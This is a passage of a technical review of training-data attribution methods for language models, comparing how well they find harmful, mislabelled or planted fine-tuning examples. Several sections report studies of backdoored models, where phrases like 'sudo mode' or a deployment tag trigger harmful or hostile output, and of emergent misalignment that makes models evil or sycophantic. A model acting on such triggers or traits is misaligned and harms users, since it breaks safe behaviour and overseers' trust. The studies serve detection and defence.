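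A more accurate influence estimate might not have won either. One method trained the model for a single step on each candidate passage and directly measured the change in its loss on the reference examples, but it reached only 50.36. A passage that helps with LAMBADA may not help with seven other tests, and passages that help individually may teach the model the same thing. A poor result in data selection can therefore come from the reference examples or the selection rule, even if the scores are accurate.

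Each method chose 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama 3.1-8B to score highly on one of three tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) or BBH (reasoning).

| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three runs | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| RepSim | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| Hidden states averaged over all tokens | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
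| Gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

Both gradient methods scored below the random average on all three tests, although some of the gaps were tiny and the random runs differed by up to 1.5 points on MMLU. Averaged hidden states matched or beat random selection on every test.

### Finding mislabelled examples

To test error detection, researchers corrupt some training labels and check whether a method ranks the corrupted examples near the top. For classifiers, they often rank examples by self-influence, the estimated effect of an example on its own loss. In the four-number model, this is the square of each gradient, which gives 9, 4, 1 and 36 for the values 1, 2, 3 and 10. The 10 ranks first, which is the right result if it is a typing error, but a correct 10 would get the same score. High self-influence therefore shows that an example is unusual, whether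 or not it is wrong.

With language models, the result can also depend heavily on the output function. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests whether methods can find training examples with corrupted responses. In one setting, TracIn scored 0.87 when the output function was the model's raw score for the answer, 0.48 when it was the loss on the whole response, and 0.10 when it was the loss on the explanation, which is about what random ranking scored. A TracIn result therefore means little unless the tester states the output function.

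### Finding harmful examples

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, compared RepSim with three gradient methods: a plain dot product, LiSSA and DataInf. The last two approximate the inverse Hessian. They fine-tuned Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on data that contained known classes of examples. They measured accuracy as how often the top-ranked example belonged to the query's class, and coverage as Recall@N, where N is the size of that class.

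The first task mixed 20 harmful examples with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the mixture with 230 harmless examples made it comply with about 90 per cent of harmful requests, compared with less than 1 per cent after fine-tuning on harmless data alone. The table shows how well the methods found the harmful examples for Llama 2, in per cent.

| Harmful : harmless examples | Dot product, accuracy | DataInf, accuracy | RepSim, accuracy | RepSim, coverage |
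|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 : 20 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| 20 : 60 | 29.2 | 52.5 | 97.5 | 49.7 |
| 20 : 230 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 97.7 | 51.3 |

RepSim's top-ranked example was nearly always harmful, but the method missed about half of the harmful examples in the larger mixtures. For Mistral, it found only 16.1 per cent of them in the largest mixture, or about three of the 20, so deleting its top 20 would have left most of the harmful data in place.

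The second task tested whether the training example each method ranked highest belonged to the same class as the query. When the classes were ten ways of transforming a sentence, RepSim matched the class every time, while the gradient methods matched it 14 to 54 per cent of the time. On arithmetic problems written from ten templates, every method matched at least 94 per cent of the time. The third task used backdoors, which are phrases such as "sudo mode" that make the model comply with harmful requests. With five different phrases in the data, RepSim identified the right one at least 95 per cent of the time, and the gradient methods did so at most 43 per cent of the time.

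These tests assume that the most influential examples belong to the query's class. Fine-tuning showed that the 20 harmful examples changed the model as a group, but not that each one had more influence than every harmless example. If any ten of them would have had the same effect as all 20, each has a leave-one-out effect near zero. The assumption also favours similarity methods, because examples of the same class resemble each other. RepSim's low recall on CATT, the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, suggests it is better at recognising a kind of example than at identifying the source of a particular fact.

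Li and colleagues offer several explanations for the gradient methods' failure. One is that damping makes the inverse Hessian close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so LiSSA and DataInf behave much like a plain dot product. LiSSA's results were indeed close to the dot product's in most tests. Another is that fine-tuning may not have converged, which makes the gradients unreliable.

The third explanation, that parameter changes may not reflect changes in behaviour, is less convincing. Li and colleagues base it on the finding that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters by about the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data removed the model's refusals. However, the influence function multiplies the parameter change by the query's gradient, so its result depends on the direction of the change as well as its size, and two changes of equal size can have very different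 predicted effects.

Gradient size may also explain part of the failure. With 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, one picked at random would be harmful 8 per cent of the time, but the example ranked first by dot product was harmful only 0.1 per cent of the time. Harmless examples with large gradients could cause this. Li and colleagues did not test gradient cosine, which removes differences in gradient size and did better than the dot product at finding toxic examples in DATE-LM.

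### Harmful examples and refusals that resemble them

In DATE-LM's filtering task, Jiao and colleagues hid 66 to 97 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned three models on the mixture. They took the unsafe examples from three datasets and tested each dataset separately. They scored rankings of the training examples by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). This is roughly the share of examples ranked at or above a given unsafe example that are unsafe, averaged over all the unsafe examples. It is 1 when all the unsafe examples come first, and below 0.01 for a random order. A harder version of the task added about 100 safe replies to harmful requests, such as refusals, to the data.

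The table shows AUPRC for Llama 3.1-8B, averaged over the three datasets. WildGuard is a language model trained to recognise unsafe exchanges, and it does not use the model under study.

| Method | Without added refusals | With added refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| RepSim | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |

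RepSim did best until the data included refusals. Many refusals share a topic and style with the unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour, so deleting them could make the model less safe. WildGuard could distinguish the refusals from the unsafe examples.

The choice of reference reply mattered even more. The main results used harmful replies supplied with the datasets. When Jiao and colleagues instead used harmful replies that a 1-billion-parameter model had produced, LESS's AUPRC fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on one dataset and from 1.000 to 0.002 on another, no better than a random order. Yet someone investigating an incident would want to know the source of the model's own reply. Success with supplied replies shows that a method can find more examples of a given kind, but not that it can explain what the model did.

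### The best detector may not be the best filter

Jiao and colleagues also removed each method's 30 highest-ranked examples and retrained the model. On one dataset, JailbreakBench, RepSim had an AUPRC of 0.980 for Llama 3.1-8B and LESS had 0.767. But after retraining, the model gave seriously harmful replies to 74 per cent of requests with RepSim's filtering and 55 per cent with LESS's, compared with 60 per cent without filtering.

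Removing 30 harmful examples is unlikely to have made the model more harmful, so the figures probably contain a lot of noise. They are averages over five sets of replies, which does not even out differences between training runs. Still, of the four filters tested, LESS led to the lowest rate of harmful replies for all three models on all three datasets, which is hard to attribute to noise alone.

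DATE-LM's fact-tracing task gives a clearer comparison. Its swapped names, such as "Canada" for "Italy", planted false answers in the model, and the queries were questions to which the model always gave the planted answer. For each changed name, DATE-LM deleted the ten examples a method ranked highest, retrained the model and counted the planted answers that remained. The results for Llama 3.1-8B were as follows.

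| Method | Recall@50 | MRR | Planted answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.626 | 0.970 | 1.0% |
| RepSim | 0.625 | 0.965 | 20.2% |
| LESS | 0.491 | 0.991 | 23.0% |
| BM25 | 0.313 | 0.826 | 27.3% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.226 | 0.303 | 32.5% |

Gradient cosine and RepSim found planted examples almost equally well, but deleting the examples gradient cosine selected removed far more of the false answers than deleting those RepSim selected. The gap in false answers removed was also large for Llama 3.2-1B, but less than one percentage point for Pythia-1B. Only the best gradient methods consistently beat the baselines at retrieval, although Jiao and colleagues write that attribution methods do so in general. RepSim, which they count as a baseline, had a higher Recall@50 than LESS and the dot product on the 8-billion-parameter model.

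The mismatch is even larger on their version of FTRACE-TREX. For Llama 3.1-8B, BM25 had a Recall@50 of 0.866, while LESS had only 0.036. When the model was retrained without BM25's top ten examples, it still answered correctly 39 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent when it was retrained without LESS's top ten.

No method was best on every task in DATE-LM. The educational classifier gave the best result in late pretraining, averaged hidden states were strongest overall in fine-tuning, and WildGuard was best at filtering when the data included refusals. Gradient methods did best in fact tracing, at least after retraining.

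### Comparing the rankings themselves

Two methods may do equally well on a task because they rank the data alike, or because different rankings work equally well. To compare scores directly, Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven base models on each of five datasets, making 35 models, and scored 1,000 random documents for each model. Their 12 methods fall into four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or shared words.

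They measured agreement in three ways. The first, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the vectors that two methods assign to the documents. If X and Y are the tables of vectors, with one row per document and each column centred on zero, then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if both methods find the same pattern of similarities between documents, up to scale. The second measure is the rank correlation between two methods' full lists of scores for the same query, averaged over queries.

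The third measure is how well one method's scores predict which of two documents the other method ranks higher. For each query, Schoenegger and Roth drew 2,000 random pairs of documents and fitted a logistic regression to make this prediction from the difference between the two documents' scores. They then measured its accuracy on pairs left out of the fitting, where guessing would give 0.5.

Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only within families, though it fell to 0.56 for two gradient methods on general instruction data. Across families, only pairings of word-overlap and embedding methods exceeded 0.65. The three measures often disagreed. For example, plain gradients and Hessian-adjusted gradients had similar vectors and predicted each other's pairwise choices well, but their full rankings were almost uncorrelated.

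Vectors with a high CKA can still give different rankings, because CKA depends mostly on the largest differences between documents. Suppose every vector has one large entry, which two methods agree on, and one small entry, which they don't. Their CKA will be close to 1. But if a query's vector is nonzero only in the small entry, the two methods can rank the documents in unrelated orders.

Agreement on pairs without agreement on full rankings is harder to explain. For a single query, the share of all pairs that two methods order the same way determines Kendall's τ, another rank correlation that Schoenegger and Roth report. Without ties, agreement on 75 per cent of pairs gives a τ of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. However, the regression fits a new slope for every query, and with a negative slope it can predict a reversed order perfectly. If two methods give the same order for half the queries and opposite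 orders for the rest, the regression's accuracy is 1 but the average correlation is 0. Such reversals could explain the result for the gradient methods, but the averages alone cannot confirm this.

Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods with weakly correlated rankings can perform similarly in practice because they agree on the relative importance of individual documents, but they leave testing this to future work. If the agreement includes reversed rankings, it would not help with data selection, because a reversed ranking puts the worst examples first.

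Two methods may also get the same test result because they agree at the top of the ranking. Suppose they choose the same ten documents out of 1,000, in the same order, and rank the rest at random. They agree on the order of only about 51 per cent of all pairs, but a test that uses only the top ten gives both the same result. Methods that choose different examples can also do equally well. Two filters could each remove a different 30 of the 97 unsafe conversations and make the model safer by the same amount.

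### From a useful selection to a causal claim

A method can find examples with a known property without estimating influence, and examples that did affect the model may lack that property. *Under the Influence* reports retraining experiments on small language models with controlled data splits. Highly scored examples were relevant on average, but some did not contain the linguistic pattern or fact being studied.

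Retraining gives causal evidence about the selected data if the comparison is fair. *Bergson* (2026) describes an experiment that used MAGIC to score individual tokens by their effect on a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of biosecurity. Retraining without the top 10 per cent of tokens raised the loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10 per cent. Both versions removed the same amount of text, so the difference shows that the choice of tokens mattered.

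It also helps to check whether removing data made the model worse in other ways. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compares a probe, LESS and a language model judge by removing up to 30,000 training examples and retraining. It finds no change in performance on mathematics or instruction-following, so a drop in harmful replies would not simply be the result of a weaker model.

Like the removal test, even a well-controlled experiment of this kind checks only which data a method selects, not the order or size of the scores. If WildGuard and an influence function selected the same examples, retraining without them would give both methods the same result, although WildGuard does not estimate influence. To test a claim about influence, researchers would also need to compare predictions with results for several different selections, as the LDS does.

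## Attribution that targets or credits internal representations

Attribution methods that target a model's internal representations (meaning b) still rank training examples, but methods that credit those representations (meaning c) may not rank examples at all.

### Making a concept the target

A single query is a poor description of a broad behaviour. Suppose a model accepts a user's false claim with the words "You're absolutely right". The loss on that reply depends on those exact words, so training examples that contain them may rank first even if other examples taught the model to flatter people. Concept Influence, the method of Kowal and colleagues, replaces the loss with the activation of a concept:

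f(x) = v · a(x),

where a(x) is the hidden state at one layer for a text x, and v is a direction. The direction can come from a probe, an SAE feature or a persona vector, which is a direction that tracks a character trait such as "evil" or sycophancy. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in a 2025 paper of that name. The rest of the influence function stays the same:

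τ(z) = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

With the minus sign, a positive score means that giving example z more weight would raise the concept's activation. Kowal and colleagues write the formula without it. The method belongs to meaning (b) and takes as input a direction, at least one text to measure it on, and a training set.

Concept Influence still needs a query, because the activation has to come from some text. Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's replies that a language model judge had rated highest for the trait. They averaged the gradients over several replies, and found little difference between using only the top reply and using the top five.

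### From an influence function to a dot product

Kowal and colleagues show that two much faster methods are approximations of Concept Influence. Their argument starts by setting the Hessian to the identity matrix, which leaves a dot product of two gradients:

τ(z) ≈ −∇f(x)ᵀ ∇L(z).

The chain rule then splits each gradient in two. Let J(x) be the matrix of rates at which the entries of the hidden state for x change with the parameters, and let g(z) be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the hidden state for z. Then

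∇f(x) = J(x)ᵀ v and ∇L(z) = J(z)ᵀ g(z).

The second equation covers only the parameters up to the chosen layer. Parameters in later layers also affect the loss, but they cannot change a hidden state that the model computes before reaching them, so they drop out of the product. Substituting gives

τ(z) ≈ −vᵀ M g(z), where M = J(x) J(z)ᵀ.

The matrix M describes how a parameter change caused by training on z carries over to the hidden state for x. Computing it takes as much work as computing the gradients, so the next step sets M to the identity as well:

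τ(z) ≈ −v · g(z).

The approximation no longer depends on the query x. It assumes that training on z moves the hidden state for every other text the same way it moves the hidden state for z.

The vector −g(z) is the direction in which the hidden state would have to move to make the training response more likely. Kowal and colleagues replace it with the difference between two hidden states, one for the prompt p with the training response r, and one for the same prompt with the model's own response r′. This gives the projection difference, a score that the persona vectors paper had already proposed:

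τ(z) ≈ v · [a(p, r) − a(p, r′)].

This step is less rigorous than the others. A training response to which the model assigns low probability may well have both a large gradient and a hidden state far from that of the model's own response, but the gradient and the difference between the hidden states are not guaranteed to point in the same direction.

The last shortcut leaves out the model's own response, which saves generating one for every prompt. The result is the vector filter:

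τ(z) ≈ v · a(p, r).

The two shortcuts can rank the same examples differently. Suppose the hidden state for training response A projects to 2.0 on the evil direction, and the model's own response to that prompt projects to 1.7. For response B, the figures are 0.7 and −0.3. The vector filter ranks A first (2.0 against 0.7), but the projection difference ranks B first (1.0 against 0.3) because B is further from what the model already does and would change it more.

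Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples.

| Method | Time in seconds | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | 1.0 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1.0 |
| Projection difference | 142 | 8.2 |
| Vector filter | 57 | 20.4 |

The times exclude computing the inverse Hessian, which only the first two methods need, so the full difference is larger. The shortcuts also run on the base model, so a developer can screen a dataset before fine-tuning on it.

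### Emergent misalignment as a test

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, is a good test for attribution because the bad reply may share neither a topic nor any wording with the training examples behind it. Those examples should be hard to identify with a method that only matches similar texts.

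Kowal and colleagues used four datasets, each half misaligned and half benign. The misaligned halves contained extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on each dataset for one epoch with LoRA, and a language model judge scored the models' replies from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy.

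They then ranked the training examples with each method and retrained the models without either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored examples. If the ranking is right, removing the highest-scored examples should lower the trait, and removing the lowest-scored examples should raise it. When both removals take out the same number of examples, dataset size cannot explain the difference between the two retrained models.

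For the evil trait on Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-scoring 10 to 20 per cent of examples could make the model more evil than training on the full mixture. With insecure code, the full mixture gave an evil score of about 1, while the selected examples gave a score roughly ten times higher.

The shortcuts did well when the training data resembled the evaluation questions, as the opinions and medical advice did. On the mathematics data, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. The projection difference sometimes did better there, but was less reliable than the gradient methods. One possible reason, based on the derivation, is that a wrong solution to an arithmetic problem contains nothing evil, so its hidden state need not project onto the evil direction, even if training on it makes the model more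 evil elsewhere. That effect depends on how the parameter change carries over from one text to another, and replacing M with the identity discards this information.

The methods ranked differently in other settings. For sycophancy on Qwen, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's existing behaviour helped because the model was already somewhat sycophantic. On Llama, influence functions did worse than the methods that use a direction. However, insecure code did not misalign Llama, so removing examples from that dataset could not show which ones caused misalignment.

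These experiments are removal tests that use the ranking in the usual way, but they measure how a judge rates the model's replies, while Concept Influence predicts the projection of a hidden state. A lower evil score is consistent with the claim that the removed examples had raised the projection, but it does not measure the projection.

Changing the target also changed the ranking considerably. On three of the four datasets, scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, even though both methods use the same training gradients and approximate Hessian. Concept Influence also agreed more closely with the two shortcuts than ordinary influence functions did.

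### Real conversations and unknown triggers

Planted data makes the harmful half of a dataset unusually distinct. Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part of OASST1, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, about 2 to 3 per cent of which are toxic. Fine-tuning on all of this English data raised the model's score on MTBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 38 to 67. It also raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3.

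They ranked the conversations by estimated contribution to the evil trait and fine-tuned new models on only the safest ones. The vector filter, the crudest method, gave the best result. The model trained on the 5 per cent of the data it ranked safest matched the full MTBench score of 67 and had an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on very small selections, though within the margin of error, and better on selections above 10 per cent.

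Fine-tuning on less data tended to leave the model safer anyway, so the choice of conversations does not fully explain the fall from 2.3 to 0.8. The evil scores are also close to zero on a scale of 100, which makes differences between methods hard to detect. Still, as in DATE-LM's data selection task, a more faithful approximation of influence did not lead to a better selection.

Both experiments needed someone to name the trait first, but a smaller experiment looked for the target automatically. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce hostile text whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. They then trained crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but read several layers at once, on the model before and after fine-tuning, using data with and without the hidden behaviour. They compared the directions of corresponding features to identify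 those that had emerged from the fine-tuning, without using knowledge of the tag.

With these features as targets, Concept Influence ranked the planted examples with an AUPRC of up to 0.946. Half of the training examples were planted, so a random order would score about 0.5. The features therefore helped find the planted data, but those examples all contained the same tag and the same kind of hostile reply, so the experiment does not show whether the approach would find the training data behind a less uniform behaviour.

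### Making a component the target

The target can also be a part of the model. Mechanistic Data Attribution, Chen and colleagues' method, is used to find which training examples help a chosen attention head form. It also falls under meaning (b).

For an induction head, the output function uses sequences in which a block of random tokens repeats, so the model can predict the repeat only by copying. It adds up how much the head itself raises the score of the correct token at each position in the repeat. For a previous-token head, the output function is the average attention that the head gives to the token just before the current one.

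The other change concerns the parameters. Chen and colleagues compute the gradients and the EK-FAC approximation only for the matrices that belong to the head:

τ(z) = −∇_C f(θ)ᵀ H_C⁻¹ ∇_C L(z),

where C marks the head's own parameters. This greatly reduces the computation, but it also narrows the question. An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. A training example that improves only the earlier head gets no credit for helping the induction head, although retraining without it could weaken both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that adding up influence along every path would make it hard to tell which head an example had helped.

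They tested the scores by retraining Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. For the 14-million-parameter model, they scored all 1,024,000 training sequences from steps 1,000 to 1,999, the period in which the induction head formed, and selected the top 100,000. In one version of the retraining, they ignored the gradients from the selected sequences, which has the same effect as deleting those sequences. In another, they inserted extra copies of them at step 900. The random seed and the order of the remaining data stayed the same.

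In all four models, deletion delayed or weakened the formation of both kinds of head, and duplication sped it up. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random sequences had little effect. The head score was the share of attention that an induction head gives to the position it should copy from. A separate check on the smallest model measured how far the correct token's score fell when the head was switched off, and it ranked the training runs in the same order.

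Random text is an easy comparison because the selected sequences are full of repetition. They include XML, LaTeX, database records and strings of meaningless repeated characters. Chen and colleagues therefore built a stricter control, matched to the selected sequences on repeated two- and three-token phrases, entropy and domain. The sequences chosen by influence still had a stronger effect than the control. Scores based on the head's full output also selected sequences with a stronger effect than scores based on its attention pattern alone. The top of the ranking stayed much the same across random seeds.

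### Speed, substitution and other heads

Deleting or duplicating the selected sequences changed how soon the induction heads formed, but the models eventually reached similar head scores. The score still rose noticeably when Chen and colleagues ignored 95 per cent of the sequences in a training window. They call the selected sequences necessary for the head's development, but these results support the weaker claim that the sequences speed it up. A test that measured only the fully trained model might find almost no effect.

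The scores were also not specific to one head. In the smallest model, the sequences selected for one induction head overlapped heavily with those selected for other induction heads, and they projected about ten times more strongly onto those induction heads than onto most other heads. Deleting or duplicating these sequences also changed the other induction heads. The method is therefore better described as finding data for a mechanism that several heads share.

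One attention head can take over another's function, which matters for testing. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads became weaker after an intervention while others became stronger, and one head's score fell by 0.26. Someone who measured only that head would conclude that the model was losing the ability to copy, even if other heads had replaced it. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads changed less, and mostly in the same direction.

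Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the average loss on the first 50. Adding the selected sequences to the training data improved both this measure and the induction heads, and deleting them made both worse. Chen and colleagues describe this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. However, because the intervention changed the training data, repetitive text could have improved in-context learning without acting through the induction heads. They accept that such confounders remain possible.

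To test whether the structure of the selected text mattered, they had a language model extract about 900 patterns from the top 2,000 sequences and write programs to generate new text from them. Inserting this synthetic text raised the head score in every model at the end of the training interval.

| Model trained | Source of the patterns | Head score without synthetic text | With synthetic text |
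|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 14M model | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 14M model | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 14M model | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 14M model | 0.508 | 0.558 |
| 160 million | 160M model | 0.508 | 0.521 |

The synthetic sequences had never been in the training set, so their effect cannot come from the particular documents that ranked first. The effect supports a broader claim about a kind of data rather than any one example. Patterns from the smallest model even worked better in the largest model than the largest model's own patterns did.

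Chen and colleagues computed scores for models of 1 and 7 billion parameters and read the highest-ranked text, but did not retrain the models. The scores for the 7-billion-parameter model took 384 GPU hours to compute. The researchers also used SAE features as targets in a 70-million-parameter model and found sequences that matched the features, such as LaTeX for a feature that responds to mathematical notation. Without retraining, these examples show only that the selected text looks relevant.

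### Giving credit to groups that share a feature

A list of influential examples leaves the reader to work out what they have in common. Kowal and colleagues automate that step by adding up the scores of all the examples in which an SAE feature is active:

credit of feature k = Σ τᵢ, over the examples i in which feature k is active.

The result is a ranking of features, which belongs to meaning (c), although each feature's credit is only a sum of example scores.

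Kowal and colleagues also took the features from a different model. They attributed the behaviour of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B but grouped its training examples with an SAE for a Gemma model. The features describe how Gemma represents the text, so they do not show which features Qwen used or how training changed those features. Kowal and colleagues chose an SAE because it was a simple and efficient way to cluster text, and they do not claim it was the best.

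In one case, the fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying and using a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The top features under ordinary influence functions concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while those under Concept Influence concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality. Nearly all of the credit for the Concept Influence features came from the misaligned half of the data. This suggests that the concept target was not affected by incidental wording in the reply.

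Kowal and colleagues also report that the top feature under Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top feature under influence functions. This ratio means little, because one score estimates a change in a projection and the other a change in a loss. Multiplying the direction v by ten would multiply every Concept Influence score by ten, even with the same data.

The sums can also mislead when features overlap. Suppose three examples have scores of 5, 3 and −1. Feature A is active in the first two and gets 8, while feature B is active in the last two and gets 2. The features total 10 but the examples total only 7, because the second example's score counts toward both features. A feature can also rank high merely because it is active in many examples.

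To test the groups, Kowal and colleagues removed every example belonging to the top features, working down the list until they had removed a set share of the dataset, and then retrained. They also ran the reverse test with the lowest-ranked features. The evil score changed more when they ranked features by Concept Influence than when they used influence functions. The difference was largest when they removed between 25 and 80 per cent of the data.

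With Concept Influence, the top fifth of the features already covered about 70 per cent of the training examples, compared with about 50 per cent for influence functions, so deleting those examples is a coarse check on the features. Deleting a feature's examples also removes everything else they contain. If an example about a conspiracy theory also contains insults, a change in behaviour after its removal does not show which of the two mattered.

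### Measuring how components respond to data

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the components of the model instead of a list of training examples. It measures how strongly a component, such as an attention head, responds to a small shift in the data distribution. The paper calls this measure a susceptibility, a term from physics for how strongly a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field.

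Training yields a single set of parameters w*, but many nearby settings have almost the same loss. The method treats these settings as a probability distribution in which a lower loss makes a setting more likely:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

L is the average loss, n is the number of samples, β sets the weight on the loss, and γ keeps the parameters close to their trained values, w*. For a component C, Baker and colleagues hold all other parameters at their trained values and measure the extra loss from changing C alone, φ_C(w) = L(w) − L(w*).

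Now suppose that a small share h of the data comes from another source, such as computer code. This changes the loss, so some settings become more likely and others less. The susceptibility is the rate at which the expected value of φ_C changes as h rises from zero:

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ_C⟩/dh at h = 0.

Computing it does not require training on the new mixture. If ΔL(w) is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data, then

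χ = −Cov(φ_C, ΔL),

where the covariance runs over settings drawn from the original distribution. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which applies the method to reward models (models that score replies), gives the intuition: the shift takes probability away from settings with an above-average ΔL and gives it to those below average. If the settings that lose probability are also the ones with a high φ_C, the expected φ_C falls.

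The same formula works for a single token y in a context x, with the loss on that token replacing the loss on the new source. Suppose we draw three settings of an attention head, with φ_C equal to 0, 1 and 2, and the token's loss minus the average loss equal to 0, 0.5 and 1. The covariance is about 0.33, so the susceptibility is −0.33. Settings that damage the head raise this token's loss more than the loss on other tokens, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. After subtracting each head's average, Baker and colleagues read a negative value as this kind of help, which they call expression, and a positive value as suppression, where the head makes the token less likely.

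In practice, they draw the settings by running gradient descent from the trained model with random noise added to each step. Every component needs its own set of draws. They describe the quality of this sampling as the method's main limitation, because the draws depend on one another and the effect of the sampler's hyperparameters on the results is poorly understood.

### A matrix of tokens and heads

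Calculating a susceptibility for every token and every head gives a matrix with one row per token and one column per head. A column scores tokens for one head, so it has the form of attribution in meaning (b). A row scores heads for one token, which is closer to meaning (c). The method's main results are patterns across the whole matrix, not individual rows or columns.

The framework also contains a form of instance-level attribution. If we replace φ_C with the loss on a query and let the shift add weight to one training example, the susceptibility becomes a Bayesian version of the influence function. However, the tokens in the matrix are samples that stand for kinds of text, so a high value suggests how more text of that kind would affect the head near the trained parameters. It does not estimate the effect one document had when the model trained on it.

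Baker and colleagues computed the matrix for a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads in two layers, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They applied principal component analysis (PCA) to it, which finds the combinations of heads that vary most across the tokens. Each component pairs a pattern in the data with a group of heads.

The first component mostly separated the starts of words from their ends, and nearly all the heads behaved alike. This component accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. The second component separated word endings from induction patterns (repeated pairs of tokens). It had positive weights on exactly the five heads that earlier work had identified as the induction circuit and negative weights on the other eleven. The grouping appeared in all four independently trained models.

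This is good evidence that the matrix reflects real structure, because the analysis did not use the earlier list of heads. But the second component explains only 1.8 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 0.4 per cent in the second, and the third component matched heads for closing brackets less clearly. Recognising the second component as the induction circuit also depended on already knowing the circuit, so it would be harder to tell which small components are meaningful in a model whose circuits nobody has studied.

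Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, looked for finer patterns in Pythia-14M. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens from 13 sources and connected each token to the tokens that the heads responded to most similarly. An algorithm then found 510 clusters, each with many connections inside it and few to the outside.

Some clusters separated different uses of the same token, such as the asterisk in a multiplication and the asterisk that marks emphasis in formatted text. Others grouped different tokens, such as the letters h, u and y used as variables after a multiplication sign. A language model wrote the cluster labels, and the researchers reviewed them. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the tokens.

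Gordon and colleagues compared the 510 clusters with SAE features and found matches for 259. They counted a match when a feature was unusually active on the cluster's tokens and inactive on tokens from randomly chosen other clusters. A missing match does not show that either method is wrong, because the SAEs came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, and a token can activate several features but belongs to only one cluster. A match shows that both methods group some of the same text, but not that training on that text produced the feature.

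The clusters also remained recognisable when the researchers recomputed the neighbours with susceptibilities from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Searching for new clusters in the larger models yielded fewer, between 241 and 358. Gordon and colleagues suggest several reasons, including noisier sampling and distances in larger models. They also note that nobody has yet demonstrated the method at frontier scale.

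### Using the matrix to choose training data

A susceptibility predicts how a component will respond to different data, so researchers can check it by changing the data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reverse the calculation. They choose a change inside the model and solve for the shift in the data that should produce it. If dh lists small changes in the weights of different kinds of data, and dμ lists the resulting changes in the components, then

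dμ = χ dh, and the smallest suitable shift is dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ now has one row per component and χ⁺ is its pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that exists for any matrix. Suppose one unit of extra code changes head A by 2, and one unit of extra legal text changes head B by 0.1. Changing head A by 1 takes half a unit of code, but changing head B by 1 takes ten units of legal text. The second shift is so large that the straight-line prediction may no longer hold. Some changes may also be impossible, because none of the available data affects the component.

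In the first experiment, which used the same 3-million-parameter design, Wang and Murfet reweighted training tokens according to the second component of the matrix, which is associated with induction. Giving more weight to the tokens at the induction end made the circuit form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. The prediction came from the whole pattern of weights across the tokens, so the test did not require choosing a ranking cut-off.

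In the second experiment, small transformers learned to classify sequences of brackets. One solution checks whether the brackets nest properly, while another only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both classify all the training data correctly but disagree on sequences such as ")(". The target was the local learning coefficient of each solution, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the parameters around it. Theory predicts that, when two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower coefficient is more likely.

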